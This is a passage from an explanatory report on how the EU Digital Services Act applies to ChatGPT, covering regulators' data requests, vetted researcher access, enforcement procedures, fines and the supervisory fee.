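The Commission and the Irish regulator must give reasons for a request and allow a reasonable time to answer it. They can request data without suspecting a breach or opening an investigation, though an investigation would give the Commission further powers. They may use the data only to check compliance with the DSA, and must take account of personal data, trade secrets and the security of the service. Article 40 gives OpenAI a right to ask for changes to a researcher's request, but not to a regulator's.

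Both regulators can also require OpenAI to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. If ChatGPT cited far fewer Irish news sites after a model update, for example, Coimisiún na Meán could ask how the search system ranks pages, what the update changed and which tests OpenAI ran beforehand. OpenAI should be able to answer these questions. It would find it much harder to explain why the model cited one source rather than another in a particular answer, because nobody can fully trace how a large language model produces its output. Repeated tests would be better evidence on that point than an explanation from OpenAI.

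### A vetted request from start to finish

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets the detailed rules for vetted researchers. Suppose OpenAI received its notice on 31 August 2026, and a media researcher at a university in Leipzig wants to know how ChatGPT treats news sites in Germany, Poland and Portugal. She applies on 4 January 2027, the first Monday after OpenAI's duties begin.

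A researcher would start with OpenAI's data catalogue. The regulation requires every designated service to describe the data that researchers could request and suggest ways of giving access. The catalogue should cover data on the risks identified in the company's own assessment. It does not have to be complete, and researchers can ask for data it leaves out. This is important because the existing catalogues are superficial, according to a September talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises the talk. Weller added that outsiders know less about how search engines organise their data than about how social networks do, so researchers have to guess what exists.

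The researcher must then meet seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises. She must:

- belong to a research organisation, such as a university
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that she needs the data, and that the amount and period are proportionate
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
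- commit to publishing the results free of charge

A researcher working outside the EU can qualify if she studies risks in the EU, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*. If she asks for personal data, she must also state her legal basis for using it and show that she has assessed the risks to the people concerned.

A researcher in Germany applies through the Commission's online portal. She can apply directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, or to the German coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which would make an initial assessment and forward the file. The Irish regulator encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's coordinator because it expects many applications. It makes the final decision either way and accepts documents only in English or Irish, so an application in German would have to be translated.

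If Coimisiún na Meán approves the researcher, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request". The request sets when access starts and ends and how it will be provided, and includes a summary of the research and the data. The regulator publishes an overview of the request on the portal, so later applicants can see what others have obtained.

OpenAI can ask for changes to a data access request only if it does not have access to the data, or if giving access would cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the same purpose. Under the regulation's recitals, commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal.

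The table shows how long the process could take if everyone uses the full time allowed:

| Step | Time limit | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher applies | None | 4 January 2027 |
| Coimisiún na Meán issues a reasoned request or explains why it will not | 80 working days | End of April |
| OpenAI asks for changes | 15 days | Mid-May |
| Coimisiún na Meán decides on the changes | 15 days | End of May |
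| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days | Early June |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days after OpenAI asks | Early July |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | About the start of September |

This adds up to eight months, and the regulator can extend the first step if it gives reasons. Mediation is voluntary, and OpenAI would pay for it. If the two sides do not agree, the regulator's decision stands. The regulation is unclear on whether OpenAI can withhold the data during mediation.

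OpenAI could also go to court. The Irish law firm Matheson advises in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal against the reasoned request itself, within tight time limits. An appeal could add months or years, since no court has yet interpreted most of these rules.

The method of access depends on how sensitive the data is. For less sensitive data, OpenAI might send the researcher a table of totals. For sensitive data, Coimisiún na Meán can require a secure processing environment, a computer system where the researcher can analyse the data but not take it away. The operator must give each researcher a personal login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power. OpenAI could operate the system itself, but a third party would be preferable if OpenAI could learn from the access records which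 problems the researcher was looking for.

OpenAI must also explain what the data means, for example with codebooks and lists of changes to its systems. It may not forbid standard analysis software or impose its own deletion rules unless the reasoned request allows it. If the researcher stops meeting the conditions, for example by taking a job at a competitor, Coimisiún na Meán can end her access after hearing her side.

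### The first year of applications

By 19 May 2026, national coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social networks, and some concerned AI features. The Commission reported that the coordinators were still assessing them, and it gave no separate figures for Ireland or Germany.

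In one public case, a research team asked the Dutch coordinator for access to TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the application on 19 February 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The regulator found that the team had failed five of the seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests and data security. Two of the researchers had taken part in an earlier pilot project on data access, but the regulator did not publish its guidance for applicants until the month it rejected the application.

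In Germany, the campaign and research organisation AlgorithmWatch applied to the Bundesnetzagentur in the first week of the new rules. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the request for Google data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the AI-generated summary. AlgorithmWatch had first tried to use the vetted route in February 2024, for a study of chatbots before the European Parliament election, but had to wait 20 months for the detailed rules.

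The status of the Google request is unclear. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study AI Overviews. Twelve days later, Bruns recorded Weller as saying that coordinators had not approved any applications. Weller's account is more likely to be right, because it covers the whole system and she advises applicants. Vermeulen and Lemoine may have meant only that AlgorithmWatch had applied.

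By mid-September, the normal 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications that the Commission counted in May. If Weller was right, the coordinators had either refused or taken extra time on each one. According to Weller, applicants go through several rounds of questions before a coordinator considers approval, and they must apply separately for each company. A researcher who wanted to compare ChatGPT with Google Search would need two approvals, both from Dublin.

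The first applications for OpenAI's data may go faster because the regulator now has some experience. But when Matheson described the process in 2026, no company had yet received a reasoned request, so neither the grounds for changes nor mediation had been tried.

### What researchers could ask OpenAI for

The regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request, including users' interactions, data used to personalise recommendations, tests of new features before launch, and records of changes to moderation systems. The examples fit social networks best, but the list is open. For ChatGPT, the most useful requests would probably be these:

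| Data | What it could show | Main objection | Less intrusive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | When ChatGPT searches, and how it rewrites users' questions | A query can identify a person | Counts by topic, country and week |
| Source selection | Which pages ChatGPT reads, cites and sends visitors to | Website owners could learn to manipulate the ranking | Totals for each website |
| Safety test results | Which problems OpenAI knew about before launch | Test prompts can reveal ways around the safeguards | Results without the prompts that worked |
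| Samples of conversations | What advice people receive in a crisis | Conversations contain highly personal information | Analysis in a secure environment, with names removed |

Article 40 does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies take advantage of this by narrowing the term to ready-made, anonymous statistics. Statistics protect users better than transcripts do, so OpenAI would have some reason to prefer them too. But a count of conversations about suicide does not show whether ChatGPT replied well, and judging that requires reading a sample of the replies.

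OpenAI could also object that it does not have the data. This is a valid objection under the regulation if the data does not exist, for example because a user deleted a conversation. It would be less convincing for statistics on mental distress, because OpenAI has already published estimates of these and must have had some way of finding the relevant conversations.

Removing names from a conversation may not make it anonymous. Someone who describes a rare illness, a job and a small town is easy to recognise, and may have mentioned relatives who never used ChatGPT. A similar problem has come up under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that makes Google share search data with rival search engines. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* reports that the Commission moved away from an anonymisation method based on how often a query occurs and towards one based on the query's length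 and the entities it mentions. The article calls this an improvement but still sees privacy weaknesses. A frequency rule would work even worse for ChatGPT. It would remove most of the data, because hardly any two people type the same long prompt.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, have no chapter on researcher access. Coimisiún na Meán can consult data protection authorities about individual requests, and probably should before it lets anyone read ChatGPT conversations.

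Researchers could partly avoid this problem by asking volunteers to download their ChatGPT history and donate it to a study, a method Weller recommends alongside official requests. But people with the most sensitive conversations would be the least likely to take part, so donated data would probably understate the risks to mental health.

Trade secrets justify fewer restrictions. Researchers can measure which sources ChatGPT uses without the formula that ranks them, and OpenAI could share totals without revealing that formula. Security is a better reason for caution with safety tests, but OpenAI could still give researchers the number of successful attacks and a description of each type.

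### A study of news sources in three countries

The Leipzig researcher could begin with only public data. She would write 200 questions about current events for each country, half on shared topics such as interest rates and half on national politics. She would ask ChatGPT these questions in German, Polish and Portuguese, using accounts located in each country with memory turned off. Repeating every question on five days would give her 3,000 answers. If each answer cited four sources, she would have 12,000 citations to sort by news outlet.

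If 30 per cent of the Polish answers cited the public broadcaster, the margin of error would be between three and six percentage points, because repeated questions add less information than new ones. That is small enough to detect a large difference between countries.

These tests would show what ChatGPT cites in reply to her questions, but not what real users ask, which pages ChatGPT reads without citing, or how often people click. She needs a vetted request for that, but she can keep it small by asking for weekly totals for each news site and country: the number of answers for which ChatGPT read the site, the number that cited it, and the number in which a user clicked the link. OpenAI could leave out any total that involves fewer than, say, 20 users.

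The results for two Polish newspapers might look like this:

| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for which ChatGPT read the site | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Answers that cited it | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Answers in which a user clicked the link | 1,200 | 600 |

In both cases, users clicked the link in 3 per cent of the answers that cited the newspaper. Newspaper B therefore gets fewer visitors because ChatGPT cites it less often, not because readers find it less appealing. That would be relevant to media pluralism, which OpenAI must consider in its risk assessment, but it would not prove that ChatGPT is unfair, because Newspaper B might mostly reprint agency reports that ChatGPT credits to the agency. The researcher could check this by reading a sample of the articles. She could also compare publishers with and without OpenAI licensing deals.

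This request would be easier to approve than most because the data contains no conversations, reveals little about how OpenAI ranks sources and concerns a risk that the DSA names. She also could not obtain the data elsewhere, which matters because Coimisiún na Meán expects applicants to consider public data first.

### Which data is public in a chatbot?

Paragraph 12 requires designated services to give researchers access, without undue delay, to data that is "publicly accessible in their online interface", including real-time data where technically possible. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and need it for their work. They do not have to belong to a research organisation. KommAustria, the Austrian coordinator, gives typical examples from recital 98 of the DSA: visible posts, the number of people they reached, and reactions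 to them.

ChatGPT has almost no publicly accessible data, because it generates each answer on request and shows it to one person. OpenAI could therefore argue that Article 40(12) entitles researchers to very little.

A good reply to this argument is that a page of Google results does not exist until someone enters a query either, yet paragraph 12 expressly covers search engines. If results made on demand did not count, the rule would hardly apply to search engines. Anyone can put the same question to ChatGPT, and the DSA's definition of a search engine allows results in any format, so a ChatGPT answer that draws on a web search is the closest equivalent to a results page.

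If ChatGPT's answers did not count as publicly accessible, Article 40 would also give researchers no right to test the service from the outside, which is how they have found most of the known errors in its answers. A researcher could not get the answers to her test questions through a vetted request, because OpenAI has no record of them until she asks.

OpenAI could still point out that a results page lists websites that already exist, whereas ChatGPT writes new text that may differ each time. This difference is greatest for answers that involve no search, where the dispute over how much of ChatGPT the designation covers would come up again.

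In Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025), Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform regulation, argues that the term should be read broadly to cover what a service displays to the public. She thinks the requirement that research be proportionate protects privacy better than a narrow definition would. She discusses social networks and does not mention chatbots, but some of her examples also apply to ChatGPT. For instance, she argues that a login anyone can create automatically should not by itself make data private. By that reasoning, OpenAI could not avoid the duty by requiring an account.

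Her approach also helps with conversations that users share by link. A user who sends a link to a friend probably does not expect a research institute to read the conversation. A link posted on a public website is different, though a researcher should still remove personal details. The descriptions of published custom GPTs are public, but they may belong to a separate service that the designation does not cover. Conversations that users have not shared are not publicly accessible under any interpretation.

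### Can OpenAI ban automated questions?

A study that asks ChatGPT thousands of questions needs software to send them, but OpenAI's terms of use have in the past prohibited users from extracting its output automatically. Developers can send automated questions to OpenAI's models through its paid API, though the results may differ from what ordinary users see because ChatGPT adds its own instructions, search system and memory.

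The Commission already rejected such a ban in its December 2025 decision against X. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, X set restrictive eligibility rules and tight quotas, reviewed applications too slowly, and prevented researchers from scraping (automatically collecting data from) its pages. The Commission concluded that a company may not use its contract terms to ban scraping by qualified researchers, set prices that restrict research, or reject people because of their affiliation or location. It also objected to X's narrow idea of systemic risk and to how few staff handled requests.

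In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers follow burdensome procedures to get public data, often leaving them with incomplete or unreliable results. By May 2026 it had accepted AliExpress's commitments on public data. X was the first company to receive a final decision and a fine over researchers' access to public data.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not rely on its terms to close the account of a qualified researcher who collects ChatGPT's answers. But unlike scraping existing posts from X, each question to ChatGPT requires new computation, so OpenAI could reasonably limit the number of questions per hour, as long as the limit left room for a serious study. A limit of 20 a day would be too low, since collecting the 3,000 answers in the news study would take 150 days.

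OpenAI could meet the duty by setting up a programme for researchers. Democracy Reporting International's *Access Granted* reports that Google's programme permits scraping, while most other services offer an API, and that almost all of them make researchers fill in an application form first. An API would suit OpenAI only if it gave the same answers as the public version of ChatGPT, because researchers would otherwise be testing a different product from the one people use.

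Many of those who have tested ChatGPT so far might not qualify under paragraph 12. A European civil liberties group that studies election advice in Hungary probably would. A commercial newspaper might not count as independent of commercial interests, and an American organisation that tests only American accounts would have to explain what its results show about risks in the EU. If OpenAI enforces its terms, paragraph 12 does not protect testers who fail to qualify, though failing to qualify does not make their tests illegal.

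It is also uncertain how far the protection extends to hostile prompts. To find out how easily ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, a researcher may have to trick it or pretend to be a child, which could break OpenAI's usage policies as well as its ban on automation. Paragraph 12 gives a right to data and does not mention exemptions from safety rules. But researchers cannot study illegal content or risks to minors properly if they may ask only harmless questions. It would be sensible for OpenAI to allow such tests on registered accounts and require researchers to report dangerous results privately before publishing them. Otherwise, a researcher could apply through the vetted route for the results of OpenAI's own safety tests, but these would cover only the questions OpenAI had chosen to ask.

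## Investigations, fines and the supervisory fee

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, approves researchers who want OpenAI's data, but only the European Commission can punish OpenAI for refusing to provide it. Article 56 of the DSA gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Articles 33 to 43, which contain all the top-tier duties. Both regulators can enforce the general duties, such as clear terms and conditions, but Coimisiún na Meán can't act against OpenAI once the Commission has opened proceedings over the same infringement.

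This division has not kept private claimants out of court, as in the Dutch case over Meta's option without profiling.

OpenAI's main financial risk still comes from the Commission. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) reports that Germany's national coordinator opened proceedings on 1.3 per cent of complaints in its first full year and imposed no fines.

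### How a case begins

The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 67, which it can send before opening formal proceedings. A company may leave a simple request unanswered, but the Commission can fine it for replying with wrong or misleading information. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for not replying.

The European Commission can send its first request for information before the top-tier duties apply. Its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* shows that Temu received one on 28 June 2024, four weeks after its designation. As of the list's 6 November 2026 update, ChatGPT's entry contained only the designation. The list covers the main enforcement steps, so it may omit less formal contacts.

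Under Article 72 the Commission can order a company to keep documents and to give access to its databases and algorithms. In December 2024 it ordered TikTok to retain data about the Romanian elections, and it gave X a similar order the following month. An early order could be important in a case about ChatGPT because OpenAI often replaces its models.

The Commission can interview anyone who agrees to talk. It can also inspect a company's premises, copy records and demand explanations of its algorithms, and the company must submit if the Commission ordered the inspection by decision. Inspectors could enter OpenAI's Dublin office but could not force their way into its offices in California. An order for remote access would probably be more useful for examining the models. The Commission's list includes no inspections so far.

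If the Commission suspects an infringement, it can open formal proceedings. Opening them does not mean it has found a breach, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing the case. Of the 25 services designated before 2026, 13 have faced formal proceedings and three have led to fines. The Commission has sent Google Search and Bing four requests for information each since 2024 but has not opened proceedings against either.

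### Urgent measures and commitments

Under Article 70, the Commission can order interim measures during proceedings if the matter is urgent because users could suffer serious damage. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. Suppose the Commission finds in March 2027 that ChatGPT often gives French voters the wrong date for the presidential election in April. An ordinary case would end long after the vote, but the Commission could order OpenAI to direct voting questions to official sites for a limited period.

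The Commission does not appear to have ordered interim measures under the DSA yet, but the threat of them led TikTok to suspend the TikTok Lite rewards programme on 24 April 2024, two days after the Commission announced that it intended to impose them. The Commission closed the case after 105 days, much sooner than any that led to a fine, by making TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme binding.

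Such promises are called commitments, and a company can offer them at any time during proceedings. If the Commission accepts them under Article 71, it ends that part of the case without a fine. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company gave it incomplete or misleading information. Breaking a binding commitment can lead to the same maximum fine as breaking the DSA.

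Commitments can settle part of a case while the rest continues. On 18 June 2025 the Commission accepted AliExpress's commitments on matters such as advertising transparency and recommender systems. That day it also issued preliminary findings against the company over illegal products, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. The July 2026 fine concerned those remaining issues.

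Meta settled later in the process. The Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram in October 2025 and on 30 November 2026 accepted Meta's commitments on reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). OpenAI could similarly settle a dispute about its reporting form or advertising repository by promising specific, easily checked changes. A promise that ChatGPT will stop encouraging emotional dependence would be harder to verify.

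### Preliminary findings and the final decision

Before the Commission can find a company in breach, it must send the company preliminary findings that explain the suspected infringement and the measures the Commission is considering. Article 79 gives the company at least 14 days to respond. The company may also examine the Commission's file, though not other people's confidential information. On 3 December 2026, the Commission issued such findings against Meta over scam advertisements and said it would consult the European Board for Digital Services in parallel.

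The Commission can then close the case or adopt a non-compliance decision. In such a decision, it orders the company to end the infringement and may fine it if it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must publish the decision, without confidential information. In X's case, the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives released the text first, in January 2026, as Fabbri reports. The Commission now links to a copy from its list.

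A company that has broken a top-tier duty then comes under what Article 75 calls enhanced supervision. It must submit an action plan in which it commits to an independent audit of the remedies. The Board has one month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough and how long the company has to carry it out.

Temu had to submit its plan by 28 August 2026, and the Commission accepted it on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu must analyse the risks of its own platform, use reliable metrics to check whether its measures work, and produce an interim assessment within four months. A similar plan could require OpenAI to measure ChatGPT's error rates before and after each change.

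The Board cannot veto a plan. It considered some of X's proposed measures insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. AliExpress's plan was due on 20 October 2026. If the company submitted it that day, the Commission's decision is due by about 20 December.

The Commission can bring further cases against a company it has already fined. In November 2026, less than a month after accepting Temu's action plan, it issued new preliminary findings against the company. The May fine was for Temu's risk assessment, while the new findings concern its measures to reduce the risk of illegal products, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. If OpenAI assessed a risk badly and also failed to reduce it, the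 Commission could likewise treat the two failures separately.

### Courts and temporary blocking

A company can challenge a fine in the General Court, normally within the same time limit as for a designation. Article 81 allows the EU courts to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An appeal does not automatically suspend the duty to pay or comply, but companies appealing EU fines can often provide a bank guarantee instead of paying immediately. The General Court took more than two years to rule on Zalando's challenge to its designation, so an appeal against a fine could take as long, before any further appeal to the Court of Justice.

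Blocking a service is the last resort. Under Article 82, the Commission can ask the Irish regulator to act only if it has exhausted its other powers under the DSA and the infringement is still causing serious harm that no other EU or national power could prevent. Before any blocking, the regulator must require OpenAI's management to adopt a plan for ending the infringement.

If that fails, the regulator can ask an Irish court to restrict access to ChatGPT for four weeks, but only if the infringement also involves a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety. The court may allow the regulator to extend the restriction. A poor risk assessment or an incomplete advertising repository would not meet the criminal offence condition, and wrong voting dates almost certainly would not either. ChatGPT repeatedly helping people commit violent crimes could conceivably meet it, but OpenAI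 would have to ignore a long series of orders first.

### The limits for OpenAI

The DSA sets three limits, all based on turnover (revenue, not profit). *T* is the worldwide turnover in the financial year before the Commission's decision. OpenAI's revenue in 2025, its latest full year, was about $13.1 billion, according to press reports.

| Type of penalty | Limit | If *T* is $13.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
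| Fine for breaching the DSA, interim measures or binding commitments | 0.06 × *T* | $786 million |
| Fine for false or missing information, refusing an inspection or similar obstruction | 0.01 × *T* | $131 million |
| Periodic penalty payment, for each day of delay | 0.05 × *T* / 365 | About $1.8 million a day |

The first two penalties punish past conduct. A periodic payment pushes a company to comply while it is still disobeying, for example by withholding information that the Commission has demanded by decision or by not carrying out its own action plan. The Commission must adopt a separate decision to impose the payment. The DSA bases the payment's limit on average daily income or turnover, and the table uses turnover.

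The total of the daily payments has no maximum. At the highest rate, 5% of average daily turnover, the payments would exceed the largest possible fine, 6% of annual turnover, after 438 days (0.06 × 365 / 0.05), whatever the company's turnover.

The figures in the table are too low for any fine OpenAI is likely to face. A fine decided in 2028 would be based on turnover in 2027, and OpenAI has been growing fast. Each additional $10 billion of annual turnover would raise the maximum fine by $600 million.

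### Whose turnover counts

Article 74 refers to the turnover of "the provider", and the Commission lists OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider's main establishment in the EU. OpenAI could argue that only the Irish company's revenue counts. That could lower the limit on fines considerably, depending on how much of the group's revenue the Irish company books.

The Commission is unlikely to accept this. A limit based on worldwide turnover would have little effect if a group could lower it by running its European service through a small subsidiary. EU competition law, which uses similar limits, generally treats a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking. The Commission also seems to have looked beyond X's Irish subsidiary, since Elon Musk complained that it had fined him personally as well as X.

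It is therefore safer to assume that the group's turnover applies, though no EU court appears to have settled the question for the DSA. Microsoft's revenue would probably not count, because Microsoft does not control OpenAI despite owning a large minority stake.

The same question arises for fines for false information. If staff in California gave the Commission an incorrect error rate through the Irish company, the maximum fine would be $131 million if based on the group's 2025 turnover. Negligence is enough for this kind of fine, so OpenAI would have to check its answers carefully even if it did not intend to mislead. The Commission's list includes no fine for false information so far.

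### How the Commission has set its fines

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the infringement and, for fines over false or missing information, any delay to the proceedings. When it fined Temu, it measured gravity by the number of EU users affected and called a failure to assess risks properly "a particularly serious infringement". It used similar reasoning for AliExpress, but also treated the novelty of the DSA as a mitigating circumstance, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*.

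These factors do not provide a formula for calculating fines. Under its guidelines for competition cases, the Commission starts from a share of the sales connected with the infringement, but its press releases on DSA fines give no such starting point. User numbers alone do not explain the amounts either. Temu's fine was higher than X's, although the Commission's list gives Temu 75 million monthly users in the EU and X about 115 million.

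The list contained three fines on 6 November 2026. The Commission has since announced further preliminary findings and commitments, but apparently no new fine.

| | X | Temu | AliExpress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | €120 million | €200 million | €550 million |
| Date | 5 December 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| Subject | Misleading verification badges, advertising repository, researcher access | Risk assessment | Risk assessment and measures against the risks |
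| Share of turnover | Roughly 5 per cent of X's own estimated revenue | About 0.4 per cent of the parent's revenue | About 0.46 per cent of the parent's revenue |
| Time from designation | 31 months | 24 months | 39 months |
| Time from opening of proceedings | Almost 24 months | 19 months | 28 months |
| Appeal | X announced one in February 2026 | Temu had until about 7 August 2026 to appeal | AliExpress announced plans to appeal and had until about the end of September 2026 |

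The AliExpress percentage is based on the €120 billion turnover that Eunews (2026) gives for its parent, Alibaba. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) confirms the fine but does not state a percentage. The Temu percentage is based on the 2024 revenue of its parent, PDD Holdings, of about $54 billion. The legally relevant year is 2025, when PDD's revenue was probably somewhat higher, which would make the percentage slightly lower.

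X is privately owned, and estimates of its annual revenue range from about $2.5 billion to $3 billion. PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) converts the fine to $140 million, which would be 4.7 to 5.6 per cent of that revenue. PPC Land writes that fines have consistently been well below the legal maximum. This is true of Temu and AliExpress, but for X it depends on whether the revenue of Musk's other companies counts.

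It is also unclear whether AliExpress has appealed. DW (2026) reported that the company planned to appeal, while Jahangir quoted it as saying it was reviewing its options.

The three cases suggest very different fines for OpenAI. If the Commission fined it the same share of revenue as AliExpress, 0.46 per cent, OpenAI would pay about $60 million based on its 2025 revenue. At 5 per cent, it would pay $655 million. The Commission may not start from a percentage, in which case the seriousness of the harm and the number of affected users would matter more than either calculation.

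Jahangir expects that later fines could be higher, because the Commission counted the early stage of enforcement in AliExpress's favour. By 2028 the DSA will no longer be new, but OpenAI could still argue that nobody had applied these duties to a chatbot before. That argument would have some force where the scope of the duties is disputed, but much less for the advertising repository, where the X decision already shows what the Commission expects.

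### How soon OpenAI could face a fine

The start of the top-tier duties is a better starting point than designation for estimating when OpenAI might be fined, because a company cannot breach those duties during the four months before they apply. From that start, the Commission took about 20 months to fine Temu, 27 months to fine X and 35 months to fine AliExpress. If OpenAI's duties begin on 31 December 2026, the same intervals would put a fine at the end of August 2028, March 2029 or November 2029.

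Temu's case was fast partly because the Commission opened proceedings about a month after the duties began, having already sent Temu two requests for information. Test purchases also gave the Commission physical evidence. It could test ChatGPT at least as quickly, but might first have to establish whether the duties cover conversations without a web search. OpenAI would have strong reason to contest that point.

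A fine before the middle of 2028 would therefore be faster than any so far, and 2029 seems more plausible if there is a fine at all. The Commission might find no serious breach or accept commitments from OpenAI, and it has never opened proceedings against the other two search engines. A fine over one of the general duties could in principle come sooner, because those duties already apply to ChatGPT. The Commission could also fine OpenAI for giving it false information, without first proving a breach of any main duty.

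OpenAI's users and investors would probably have long notice of a fine. The Commission published preliminary findings 10 months before it fined Temu, 13 months before it fined AliExpress and almost 17 months before it fined X. Even 10 months would give OpenAI time to offer commitments or change the product. But later improvements do not erase a past infringement, as Temu found.

### American objections

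US Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded to the fine on X by accusing Europe of targeting American companies, according to Tech Digest's *EU fines X €120 million for violating Digital Services Act*. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen denied that the fine was censorship.

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative warned that the US could restrict European service companies if the EU continued to act against American ones. Later that month the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. One of the campaigners heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had tested OpenAI's reporting form. The Commission condemned the bans and said that the EU has the right to regulate its own market and applies its rules without discrimination.

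The record of fines supports the Commission's position that it does not discriminate against American companies. Two Chinese-owned marketplaces account for €750 million of the €870 million in fines so far. EU Law Analysis (2025) also points out that nearly half of the companies with designated services are not American, including European companies such as Booking.com and Zalando.

Three fines are a small sample, however, and American companies could soon account for a larger share. Meta faces several sets of preliminary findings, and the Commission is still investigating X over Grok. A rule that applies to everyone can also cost American companies more, because they operate so many of the largest services. That would be an objection to the DSA's design, whereas Rubio's accusation is about how the Commission uses it.

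The Commission fined X despite warnings from Washington and has continued its cases against Meta. But outsiders cannot tell whether American pressure has led it to delay other decisions or set lower fines to avoid a trade dispute. If the Commission investigated OpenAI, the American government would have a reason to intervene on that company's behalf too.

### The supervisory fee

Under Article 43, designated companies must pay the Commission an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. A company's share depends on the average number of monthly users its services have in the EU. The fee may not exceed 0.05 per cent of the company's worldwide net income in the previous financial year. This limit is based on profit, unlike the limits on fines, which are based on turnover.

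Leaving aside any redistribution between companies, the basic calculation is the smaller of two amounts:

- *C* × *U* / *S*, where *C* is the total cost of supervision, *U* is the number of users of the company's designated services, and *S* is the number for all designated services together
- 0.0005 × *N*, where *N* is the company's worldwide net income

The user counts on the Commission's list add up to roughly 4 billion, because most people use several services and are counted once for each. ChatGPT's 159.1 million users are about 4 per cent of that total. For every €50 million of supervision costs, OpenAI's share would be about €2 million. It would owe the full €2 million only if its net income were at least €4 billion.

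OpenAI reportedly made a large loss in 2025. The supervisory fee is limited to zero for a company without net income, so OpenAI would pay no fee while it makes losses, however much work ChatGPT causes the Commission. Meta has criticised this rule, arguing that loss-making companies escape the fee even if they have many users.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023 in the General Court and won on 10 September 2025. The court held that the Commission should have set out its method of counting users, an essential part of the calculation, in a delegated regulation rather than in the individual fee decisions. The European Parliament and the Council can block a delegated regulation but not an individual fee decision. The court did not reject the idea of a fee based on user numbers.

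The court kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could replace them. To do so, the Commission must set out the method for counting users in a delegated regulation and base new fee decisions on it. If the method counted people who only chat with ChatGPT as well as those who search, OpenAI's share of the fees would increase. The method could not remove the limit of 0.05 per cent of net income, because the DSA itself sets that limit.
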